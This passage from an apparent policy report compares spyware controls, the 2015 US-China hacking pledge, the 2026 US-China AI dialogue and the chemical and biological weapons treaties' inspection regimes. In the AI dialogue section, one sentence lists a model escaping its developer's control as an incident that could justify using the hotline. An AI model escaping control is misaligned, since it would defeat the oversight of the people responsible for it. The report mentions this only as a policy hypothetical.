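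In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens American security or that foreign governments have misused. The State Department then introduced visa bans for people who misuse spyware or profit from its misuse, and for their close relatives. In 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa. Visa records are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly the State Department applies its policy. The record on the other measures is clearer.

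| Measure | What has happened since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Order on government use (2023) | Officials said in May 2025 that it would stay |
| Trade blacklist (2021, 2023) | NSO was still on it in June 2026 |
| Treasury sanctions (2024) | Lifted for three people linked to Intellexa |
| WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO (2019) | Damages cut from $167 million to about $4 million; a court order now forbids NSO to target WhatsApp |

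The Trump administration has kept most of the policy it inherited, but has not generally tightened it. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that officials turned down NSO's representatives, who had come to Washington hoping to get the company off the blacklist. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, found that the Commerce Department neither added anyone to the blacklist nor removed anyone in the first half of 2026.

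The main reversal is that the US lifted sanctions on three people accused of working on Predator spyware. These had been the first American sanctions over alleged misuse of spyware, according to Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2026). One of the three had been a top Intellexa executive, and another owned a firm that processed its payments. The Record could not establish whether they still held those positions. If they had left, lifting the sanctions could have been a sensible reward, but the government would have needed to say so for other executives to learn that leaving can end sanctions.

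The order on government use is also limited, since agencies can still buy from vendors that pass its test. In August 2025 the immigration enforcement agency ICE revived a $2 million contract with the vendor Paragon that the Biden administration had paused to check whether it complied with the order. Earlier that year, members of an Italian migrants' rights group and a journalist had learned that someone had targeted their phones with Paragon's spyware. Freedom House cites reports that an Italian official admitted the intelligence services had authorised its use against some of the targets.

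### WhatsApp against NSO

Companies can sometimes impose penalties themselves on spyware vendors that attack their products. In 2019 NSO used WhatsApp to attack about 1,400 accounts in 20 countries, including those of journalists, human rights advocates and officials. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued. Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again* reports that a jury awarded Meta $167 million six years later.

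In October 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton reduced the punitive damages against NSO to about $4 million because she found them excessive, but she also ordered the company to stop targeting WhatsApp and its users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The order was more valuable than the damages because a vendor can treat $4 million as a business cost, but losing access to one of the world's most widely used messaging services makes its product worse. NSO has appealed against the order.

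Enforcing the order has proved difficult. In June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that fewer than ten users, most of them in Jordan and Lebanon, had been sent NSO-linked messages meant to lure them to malicious websites. A Meta investigator also told the court that he had found 23 new accounts with technical signs of NSO testing. Meta would not explain in detail how he had recognised them, because spyware companies could then learn to avoid detection.

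On 16 October Hamilton refused the request, ruling that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Access Now replied that forcing platforms to reveal their methods would leave the spyware industry with complete impunity. That risk is serious, but a court can hardly punish a company on the word of one witness whose methods nobody may examine.

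Secrecy also hinders arms control, where Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse inspections because the inspector would learn too much. With spyware, the party that detected the violation would have to reveal its own secrets to prove it. Apple dropped its lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for much the same reason. Even a binding rule with a willing enforcer and a court behind it may therefore fail because nobody is prepared to disclose the evidence.

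### Changes in buying, selling and abuse

The American order is the clearest change in purchasing, and it effectively closed a very large market to NSO. On the selling side, Stars and Stripes reports that the blacklist has significantly damaged NSO's finances, and the company's lobbying in Washington suggests the same. In 2026 a Greek court also convicted spyware executives, which Meta calls the first criminal conviction of its kind. The order, the blacklist and the Greek convictions did not depend on the Pall Mall texts.

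Evidence that abuse has fallen is harder to find. The drop from 1,400 targets in 2019 to fewer than ten in 2026 does not establish this, because the later figure counts only the attempts that Meta noticed and attributed in one campaign. NSO's chief executive has confirmed in court that the company looks for other ways into phones, such as through browsers and operating systems, and WhatsApp would not see those attacks. Damage to one vendor may also help its competitors. The organisers of the Process themselves said in 2025 that the market was growing.

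The Code's effects, if any, are mostly invisible. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center told Starks that countries are taking steps at home but nobody has a coherent way to track them. Paulus credits the drafting with starting debates inside governments that had never discussed their use of these tools. Britain and France run quarterly workshops for the supporters and intend to measure progress. The most convincing evidence would be a list of the export licences that supporters have refused and the vendors they have excluded, but the Code does not require anyone to publish one, and Paulus doubts that governments would volunteer for real accountability.

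### Absent vendors and the power of buyers

Critics have complained since 2024 that the wrong companies attend. Firms such as NCC Group, YesWeHack and Thales took part early on but do not sell services that help governments hunt dissidents abroad. Some participants want vendors with bad records to join, hoping to reform them. The Record reports that Amnesty International wants such companies kept out until they show a commitment to reform, because attending could help them repair their reputations.

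NSO had begun to engage with the Process by April 2025, according to The Record's sources. Diplomatic sources have since told Panagiotopoulos that the Process will not consult companies that are under sanctions or facing legal proceedings in participating states. This policy protects the Process's credibility, but it gives the guidelines no direct influence over NSO.

The organisers say governments can influence these companies as customers and regulators. The Code covers states in both roles, and Martin reports that pressure to follow the industry guidelines should come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export. A vendor that wants a contract with a German or Japanese agency would then have to show how it treats its other customers.

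This is the best argument for the coalition, though it has limits. Even if all 27 supporters buy intrusion tools, they make up about a quarter of the countries that British intelligence counts as buyers. They include some of the richest, so they probably account for more than a quarter of the spending, and the American blacklist shows that access to technology can matter to a vendor as much as sales. But a vendor in Israel or India can get its export licence from a government outside the coalition and sell to the other seventy or so countries. Paulus also worries that a sharp division between responsible and irresponsible firms might drive some of the irresponsible ones underground, where they would be harder to watch.

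Some participants in the Pall Mall Process think Britain and France want to restrict other countries' access to spyware while promoting their own spyware industries. This suspicion will be hard to dispel while the Process does not cover the tools that governments make for themselves, and it gives countries that can only buy spyware a reason not to join.

AI could weaken the buyers' position further. It was a main topic at the November conference, and the Code's supporters expect it to make intrusion tools easier to obtain and harder to monitor. Governments have leverage over this market as long as other governments need specialist vendors. That leverage would shrink if an intelligence agency could produce working exploits with a general-purpose model.

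## What do agreements between two rival powers achieve?

The United States and China have one well-documented agreement on a dual-use technology, a 2015 pledge not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Since 2024 they have added several looser understandings on AI. Negotiators agreed on the pledge in only weeks, and by one account it lasted only months, which gives some idea of what the AI understandings may achieve.

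### The 2015 pledge

In late August 2015 the Washington Post reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals who had profited from stolen American trade secrets. Xi Jinping was due in Washington within a month, and sanctions would have spoiled the state visit. China sent its security chief, Meng Jianzhu, ahead to negotiate, and the two presidents announced the pledge on 25 September.

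The two governments declared that neither "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. As Lewis notes in the RUSI article on the UN talks, this implicitly left both free to spy for traditional national security purposes. Whether an intrusion broke the pledge therefore depended on its motive. Hacking an aircraft manufacturer was acceptable if the air force wanted the designs but not if a rival manufacturer did, and the victim would see the same intrusion either way.

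The G20 adopted similar wording that November. Its version is slightly stricter because it drops the word "knowingly", but it uses "should", whereas the two presidents said what their governments would not do.

The two governments also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline. The ministers met three times before Obama left office. The first Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a new forum, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed.

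### The evidence on compliance

The best-known count comes from the security firm FireEye, which tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for the Chinese state. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), it reported that their successful break-ins had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

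Some of the forbidden hacking seems never to have stopped. In October 2015 another security firm, CrowdStrike, said that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies since the announcement, starting the next day.

Accounts differ on when theft resumed in earnest. Lewis writes that the agreement collapsed after a few months and that the United States did not object. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency did complain publicly that China was well outside the bounds of the agreement, but by then the two countries were in a trade war and the United States had other reasons to say so.

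There are three main explanations for the decline. The simplest is that China kept its word for a while, but this cannot explain why the decline started in 2014, before China made its promise. American pressure might explain the timing, since the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May of that year. If so, the threat of punishment contributed more to the decline than the promise did.

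The second explanation is that Xi was reorganising the armed forces. His anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to hack for private clients, and at the end of 2015 the military merged its cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. FireEye's figures fit this explanation fairly well, because they cover 26 countries, most of which had no such agreement with China.

The third possible explanation is that Chinese hackers became harder to catch. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and it described the remaining operations as more focused and calculated. If more skilled hackers had replaced those who were easier to detect, the count would have fallen even if the losses had not.

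These explanations are compatible. A government that was already bringing its hackers under central control and faced sanctions gave up little by promising to stop the crudest theft. The states that renounced destructive anti-satellite tests also gave up little, since most of them had never been able to carry one out.

A fall in detected intrusions does not show that China kept its 2015 pledge on hacking, because restraint, reorganisation and better concealment would all produce one. Even so, the pledge was relatively easy to check, because the hackers had to enter American computers, where American companies and agencies could look for them without China's help. If a state broke a promise about how it runs its own armed forces, the other party would have no such traces to look for on its own systems.

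The two governments may also have disagreed about what counted as a breach. According to Lewis, China argued that stealing purely commercial technology to build up its technology base was a matter of national security. Private Chinese hackers were also stealing from both foreign and Chinese companies, and the government was unable or reluctant to control them. Better detection would not have resolved the disagreement, and it would have helped with the private hackers only if Beijing had been willing to act on the evidence.

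### AI talks from Geneva to Washington

| Date and place | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials exchange views on AI risks | Separate accounts from each side |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in each government's account of the meeting |
| May 2026, Beijing | The two governments will start an AI dialogue | Remarks by officials on both sides |
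| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Written, in each government's account of the summit |
| 10 November 2026 | The dialogue should cover how to test models before release | American official's remark |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | AI must always stay under human control | Chinese readout of Xi's words |
| 20 November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions | American official's remark about the Shenzhen meeting |

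None of these is a jointly signed text. At the first official talks on AI between the two governments, in Geneva, the Americans raised Chinese misuse of the technology and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two governments did not hold a second round while Joe Biden was president.

The nuclear statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI that warns of an incoming attack or recommends a response. Neither government said how the other could check that it was complying. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, which carries a report by the news agency AFP.

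The talks restarted when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed the following week that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Misuse by such groups is an easy place to start because addressing it restricts neither government, just as states found it easier to write a treaty on cybercrime than on their own hacking.

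When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House said the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". It also said they had agreed to set up a channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives a very similar Chinese account, but says only that the two sides agreed to establish the dialogue, and puts the next round in November.

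The White House also said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Anyone can check this claim, and the Chinese state news agency was still writing "artificial intelligence" the next day and again in November. The name itself is unimportant, but the example shows how freely each side can describe what the other has accepted when there is no joint text.

### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

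By early December, no public report had mentioned a November session or any use of the channel. "Next" in both September accounts probably refers to talks held just before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges on AI during that month's trade consultations, which suggests the dialogue began as an item on the trade negotiators' agenda.

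The Korea Times took the promised November exchange to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments met their deadline, but with an hour-long conversation that also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan. Alternatively, officials may have met without announcing it. If neither is true, the deadline passed without an exchange.

Bessent spoke about the dialogue at a meeting of the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying the two countries had "begun that important work". He expected them to exchange good practice on evaluating advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. According to the report, the two sides were still "establishing" the incident channel, so it was presumably not yet in operation seven weeks after the summit.

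The governments have moved faster on trade than on AI. Their new Board of Trade, which also came out of the May and September summits, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Its negotiators can discuss tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, while those in the AI dialogue have nothing comparable to exchange.

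Even a working channel between the United States and China would need rules that neither government has published. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. A cyber attack run by AI agents, a model escaping its developer's control or the theft of a model might qualify. In each case, the government using the channel would reveal something about its own technology or failures.

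Hotlines involve a milder form of the conflict between transparency and security that makes arms inspections hard to agree on. A hotline is much safer than an inspection because the caller chooses what to disclose. But when no call comes, the other side cannot tell whether nothing has happened or its rival chose not to call.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention military decisions.

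That claim comes from Bessent, who told the business channel CNBC the next day that the leaders had reached an agreement on the subject. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included it.

Bessent also gave three descriptions of the agreement that differ in meaning. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said later in the interview that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

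If a general ordered an offensive and sent out drones that choose their own targets, the drones would break the first rule but not the third, since a human would have launched the operation. Either army would give up almost nothing by accepting the third rule, because no government is known to want a machine to start a major operation by itself. The first rule would ban many of the weapons that states have been arguing about in Geneva.

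The word "involved" is also vague, since it could arguably describe an officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions. Liao warned that commanders under pressure in wartime could come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

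The leaders did put other things in writing that day. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes a declaration they issued with Vladimir Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The two leaders may have run out of time on AI, or one of them may not have wanted to be bound. Or Xi may have said something general about human control, which Bessent then reported as an agreement. The Chinese readout fits this last explanation best, though it doesn't rule out the others.

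The American armed forces are expanding their use of AI. Frudd (2026) notes in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. These plans are compatible with Bessent's looser versions of the understanding but would be hard to reconcile with the strictest one.

### What Trump said about regulation

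Reports disagree on what kind of AI regulation Trump rejected in a speech at the same summit. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", as do Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* and VOA. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on notes that White House reporters share with one another, gives the phrase as "robust regulation".

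No official transcript seems to be public, so the wording is unconfirmed. "Globalist" is more likely, because several news organisations quote the sentence that way and reporters write the shared notes in a hurry.

An objection to robust rules would apply to almost any serious agreement, including one with China alone, whereas an objection to globalist rules is mainly about the UN and similar bodies. The second reading fits what Trump said elsewhere. After the summit, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, and he then spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November. But neither leader has named any of these regulations.

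### Why two governments can agree faster than 193

The UN's expert groups took eleven years to produce the cyber norms, while the 2015 pledge took about a month. Part of the reason is that agreement becomes less likely as more governments have to accept a text. If each government had a 98% chance of accepting, independently of the others, two governments would both accept 96% of the time, but all 193 UN members would do so only about 2% of the time. Governments actually move in blocs, so the odds at the UN are better than this. The Strategist's *Controlling cyber conflict* (2017) describes how the expert group became more unwieldy and more political as it expanded from 15 members to 25.

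Lewis adds that universal talks include a few states too large to ignore, whose diplomats often act as spoilers. In talks between two governments, either one can also block a deal, but each has only one other party to satisfy and can offer it something in return. In 2015 the United States could hold back sanctions, and China could offer a pledge that made the visit a success.

Two governments can also discuss difficult subjects separately. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that leaving American chip exports to other meetings might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. This makes the AI talks easier to start, but it also excludes chip exports, the subject on which the United States has the most to offer China.

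Rival powers can agree quickly on a text that requires little of them, but they are the two parties least likely to trust each other to keep a more demanding one. A quick agreement is therefore not good evidence that they have committed to much.

### Other states, companies, enforcement and continuity

Other governments can adopt what two powers have agreed, as the G20 did in 2015, but they need a written text to do so. The September outcomes commit the United States and China only to talk and to warn each other. Bessent has given different versions of the understanding on military decisions, so a third country would have to choose between them before adopting it.

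The September statements on the dialogue and the channel also omit private companies, although a company would often be the first to know that something had gone wrong with its model. A government can pass on a warning only if the company tells it in time. The 2015 pledge had the same weakness, because it bound two governments while some of the thieves were private.

None of the understandings includes a penalty for breaking it. In 2015 the pressure came from a threat of sanctions outside the agreement, and it eased once Xi had made the pledge. If Lewis is right that the United States did not object when the theft resumed, the pledge was not enforced even by a public complaint. On AI, neither government has said what it would do if the other ignored an incident or handed a major decision to a machine.

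Agreements that rest on personal relations are especially hard to sustain when leaders change. In Shenzhen Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The cybercrime dialogue did not last long after Obama left office, and Biden's Geneva talks led to nothing further under Trump until the new start in May. The present arrangements could lapse in the same way, perhaps sooner. The trade truce that helps to sustain them runs only until 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who see new chip restrictions and changing politics in Washington as threats to the whole relationship.

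Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, sees the September outcomes as an effort to prevent this. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Wang argues that working-level talks and crisis procedures could make stability less dependent on the two leaders. The armed forces are also supposed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Wang's argument is plausible if officials start to meet regularly, and the leaders will have another chance to set dates if they meet as expected at the G20 in Miami in December.

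### Neither government will slow down

Trump said after the Washington summit that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was at least a year ahead. Bessent likewise treated the understanding on military decisions as separate from the race, in which he said "we must stay ahead".

China has been less blunt, but it has not offered to slow down either. Its foreign ministry speaks of promoting the "development and governance" of AI together, and Xi has called for human control without mentioning pace. At home, the State Council aims under its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 90% of the economy and society by 2030.

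Governments that are racing each other can still cooperate on some things. Each gains if terrorists cannot get hold of a dangerous model, and each would want early warning of an accident. Sharing methods for testing models is harder, because a good test may reveal what a developer knows how to build. Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover testing methods. Six weeks earlier, Trump had said "I'm not looking to open it up" when asked about cooperation with China.

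## How did the chemical and biological weapons treaties deal with private industry?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, lets international inspectors into private factories in almost every country, while the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Both ban weapons whose ingredients and equipment belong largely to companies, so comparing them is probably the best way to learn how to check compliance with rules on privately owned technology.

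### How a chemical company comes under inspection

The chemical treaty sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals that have little or no peaceful use or that armies developed as weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The other two schedules cover chemicals with larger commercial uses. A fourth category covers most other organic chemicals, because a plant that makes them might be able to switch to making a weapon.

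| Category | Example | A company must report yearly amounts above | Inspectors can visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams, for research or medicine | Any reported site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne for most, less for the most toxic | Ten times the reporting limit |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
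| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A company that makes 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must, under national law, report this to its government's national authority, the office that handles the treaty. The authority then declares it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Because 15 tonnes is above the 10-tonne threshold for inspection, the OPCW can send inspectors for up to four days with 48 hours' notice. They compare the company's records with its equipment and stocks, and look especially for any sign of a Schedule 1 chemical. For plants in the last two rows, the notice is five days and the inspection normally lasts one day.

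Such visits are routine and do not imply suspicion. The OPCW used to plan 241 a year, but cut the number during the pandemic and planned only 200 for each of 2024 and 2025. The last category in the table accounted for 130 of those 200 visits but has several thousand plants, so most of them can expect a visit only rarely. The OPCW's power to enter a factory comes entirely from this treaty and the national laws that carry it out, so it has no such power over AI companies.

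### Managed access

Companies worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets, a commercial version of the conflict between transparency and security. Managed access rules addressed this worry, and the American chemical industry helped develop them, according to Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*.

The inspectors first negotiate with the host government over what they will do and which parts of the site they will see. The host can then protect its secrets, for example by covering equipment, removing papers or limiting the inspection to some of the buildings, which the team picks at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way. If a reactor's design is secret, a company might cover the reactor and let the team test its waste.

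Chemical companies had good reasons to help draft these rules. Governments were going to send inspectors regardless, and companies that took part could make sure the rules suited a working plant. The companies also did not want the public to associate them with nerve gas.

Chemical companies also stood to lose customers if their country stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members cannot trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and they need an assurance about the end use before selling a non-member anything in Schedule 3. American producers would therefore have lost some of their foreign trade if the United States had not joined, and they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. This penalty is effective only if most of the market is inside the treaty. If the largest producing countries had all refused to join, the members would have been short of customers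 instead.

### The inspection nobody has asked for

Under the treaty, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that member's territory, declared or not, and the host cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 governments, vote against it within 12 hours.

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have preferred ad hoc missions, which the OPCW has carried out in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. They probably avoid challenge inspections because each one is a public accusation, which helps the accused state if inspectors find nothing. The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation unless a state asks for one (OPCW,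 2025).

Lack of use has also left the system unready. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named a point of entry for inspection teams, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies the teams could use. Inspectors normally have to leave after seven years, so the organisation loses experienced staff, though it can now rehire some of them.

Syria shows how much a government can hide from inspectors who depend on its declarations. It joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a stockpile. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (May 2026) reported that an OPCW team had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. The team had the support of Syria's new authorities, who had no reason to protect the previous government's secrets. Routine visits to companies are a good way to prevent the misuse of legitimate plants, but they are a much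 weaker check on a government that keeps its weapons elsewhere.

### Why biology is harder to inspect

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto. The convention's negotiators did not insist on a stronger procedure, partly because many governments in the early 1970s thought biological weapons had little military use.

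In *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, Tucker explains why inspections were difficult to add later. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent but only a small amount of a biological one, which modern fermentation tanks can produce from a starter culture within days. Vaccine makers also grow dangerous microbes, and doctors use botulinum toxin as a medicine, so whether a plant breaks the ban may depend on what its owner intends. Finally, advanced drug plants have built-in cleaning systems that could remove every trace of an agent in a few hours, so even the 48 hours' notice given for a chemical inspection would be far too long.

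In 1995 the convention's members began to negotiate a protocol, an additional binding agreement, to deal with this. By 2001 their chair, Tibor Tóth, had compiled a 210-page draft. It would mainly have required states to declare facilities capable of military use, accept routine visits to them, and allow short-notice investigations of suspected breaches. Tucker notes that the draft was meant to make cheating more complicated by opening up the places where it could most easily occur, not to detect it as reliably as the nuclear and chemical treaties do.

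The American drug industry accepted part of the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. In August 2000, members of its trade association, PhRMA, published a joint paper with members of the Federation of American Scientists, which wanted a strong protocol. Both groups supported annual declarations, investigations of suspected breaches, and managed access for every visit, with a company's own site managers deciding what inspectors could see. But PhRMA opposed routine visits, which it thought would put secrets and reputations at risk for too little benefit. Its members had more to lose than most chemical companies, because a single strain of bacteria can represent a large part of a drug company's investment, and an inspector might be able to carry it away.

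Governments also argued about how an investigation should begin. Some wanted an investigation to go ahead unless three-quarters of a council voted to stop it, as in the chemical treaty. The alternative was to require a three-quarters vote to start one, which would let 11 governments on a council of 41 block an investigation of an ally.

### The American rejection in 2001

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that an American review had found 37 problems with the draft. Mahley argued that inspections could expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence programmes (research on protection against biological attack) but would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at suspicious plants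 abroad.

This argument had some merit, since an honest country with a large biotechnology industry could lose a great deal from visits that a cheating country could easily pass. The United States also judged the draft by whether it could verify compliance, which was a weaker argument because the drafters had promised less than that.

According to an official close to the talks, the United States was the only participating country that opposed the protocol. Some governments suggested going ahead without the United States, but Tóth decided this made little sense because the country had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. The negotiators also needed consensus.

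Many people blamed the drug companies for the US decision on the biological weapons protocol. On the day it was announced, Mahley denied that the industry's lobbying was the basis of the decision, which he attributed to an assessment by all the agencies of the US government (USINFO, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He would have had reason to deny it even if it were true, but a later academic study of the industry's role largely supports him.

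The study finds that the industry's demands for managed access helped to weaken the proposed inspections, which made American officials more doubtful that the inspections would work. However, it holds the government mainly responsible, partly because the government had helped to create the industry's distrust. In February 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana as part of an exchange between Russia, the United States and Britain. The State Department, which coordinated the visit, handled it badly, and this made companies warier of international inspections. The Defense Department and the CIA also had reason to oppose the protocol, because inspectors might have discovered their secret biodefence research.

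The change of president is further evidence that lobbying did not decide the matter. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that the Clinton administration would have embraced the protocol. The industry had also objected to routine visits under Clinton, so if Harris is right, its objections cannot explain why the US position changed. Colin Powell, the new secretary of state, claimed that Clinton's officials would probably have rejected the draft too. Both had an interest in their own account, and nobody can now test either one.

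### What got inspectors into chemical plants

The draft protocol to the biological weapons treaty contained managed access rules nearly identical to those in the chemical weapons treaty. Protecting trade secrets was probably necessary in both cases, but it was clearly not enough.

Whether the materials can be counted seems to matter more. With a limit in tonnes, a company can work out in advance whether the rules apply to it, and an inspector can compare what went into a plant with what came out. Neither is possible with a culture that fits in a test tube and multiplies. The drug companies were therefore being asked to risk valuable secrets for inspections that their own government did not expect to catch any violators.

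Companies also had less commercial reason to cooperate, because the biological convention has no equivalent of the chemical treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members. An American company could not expect its support for the protocol to save it from losing export markets. During the protocol talks, several developing countries wanted freer trade in biotechnology in exchange for accepting inspections, and Mahley accused some governments of trying to undermine the Australia Group, in which like-minded states coordinate their export controls.

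Another difference between the two industries is that chemical companies helped to design their inspections, whereas drug companies had a bad experience with the Pfizer visit before the protocol negotiations began. This probably hardened the drug companies' opposition, although by 2000 they were willing to accept two of the draft's three main elements.

Two treaties are too few to show which condition was decisive. They also differed in how much the United States government had to keep secret, which had little to do with companies. By the 1990s it had decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so it had fewer chemical secrets to protect, but it was still running secret defensive projects in biology. If those projects were the main obstacle, the protocol would have failed even with strong support from the drug industry.

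### What an unverified ban missed, and what it still does

The Soviet Union joined the biological convention and then secretly built the largest known biological weapons programme. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed drugs and vaccines. Western governments knew little about the network until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

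American and British officials visited four Soviet sites in January 1991 and four more in Russia in 1993 and 1994, but their hosts kept them out of the areas they most wanted to see. The Pfizer visit was part of the return programme, so an American company let visitors in while suspicious parts of the Russian sites stayed closed. The three governments had abandoned the exchange by 1996.

Even so, the ban seems to have influenced what governments are willing to say. When anthrax leaked from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat rather than claiming a right to the weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such excuses as evidence of a norm, and hardly any government has openly defended biological weapons since. Mahley, while rejecting the protocol, insisted that the ban was still a "solemn obligation" for all 143 members.

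The norm's effect on what governments do is harder to judge. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Geneva meetings for two decades, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people feared, and that the convention played a major part in this. Tucker, writing in about 2002, was less impressed, counting roughly a dozen countries that had the weapons or were pursuing them, up from five when the convention took effect. That is still a small minority of states, but some of the others may have stayed away because germs are slow and hard to control in battle, which would have put off many generals even without a treaty.

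### The talks in 2026

After 2001, the convention's members did not return to verification until a conference at the end of 2022, where they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Compliance and verification were among the group's seven topics. According to a UN transcript, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference regards breaking the deadlock as its main achievement.

The working group needs consensus. It hoped to finish in December 2025, but by then delegates had agreed on only about half of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By the end of the ninth session in August 2026, they had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or in informal consultations, including almost all of the detailed provisions on what verification talks should cover.

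The report is further from completion than that percentage suggests. Delegates have accepted each paragraph only on condition that they accept the whole report, and on the first day of the August session some refused to confirm wording they had already approved informally. The remaining text includes some of the hardest questions. The United States has queried references to "legally-binding" measures, and Russia and Iran have objected in recent sessions. States are also still divided over export controls, as they were in 2001, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

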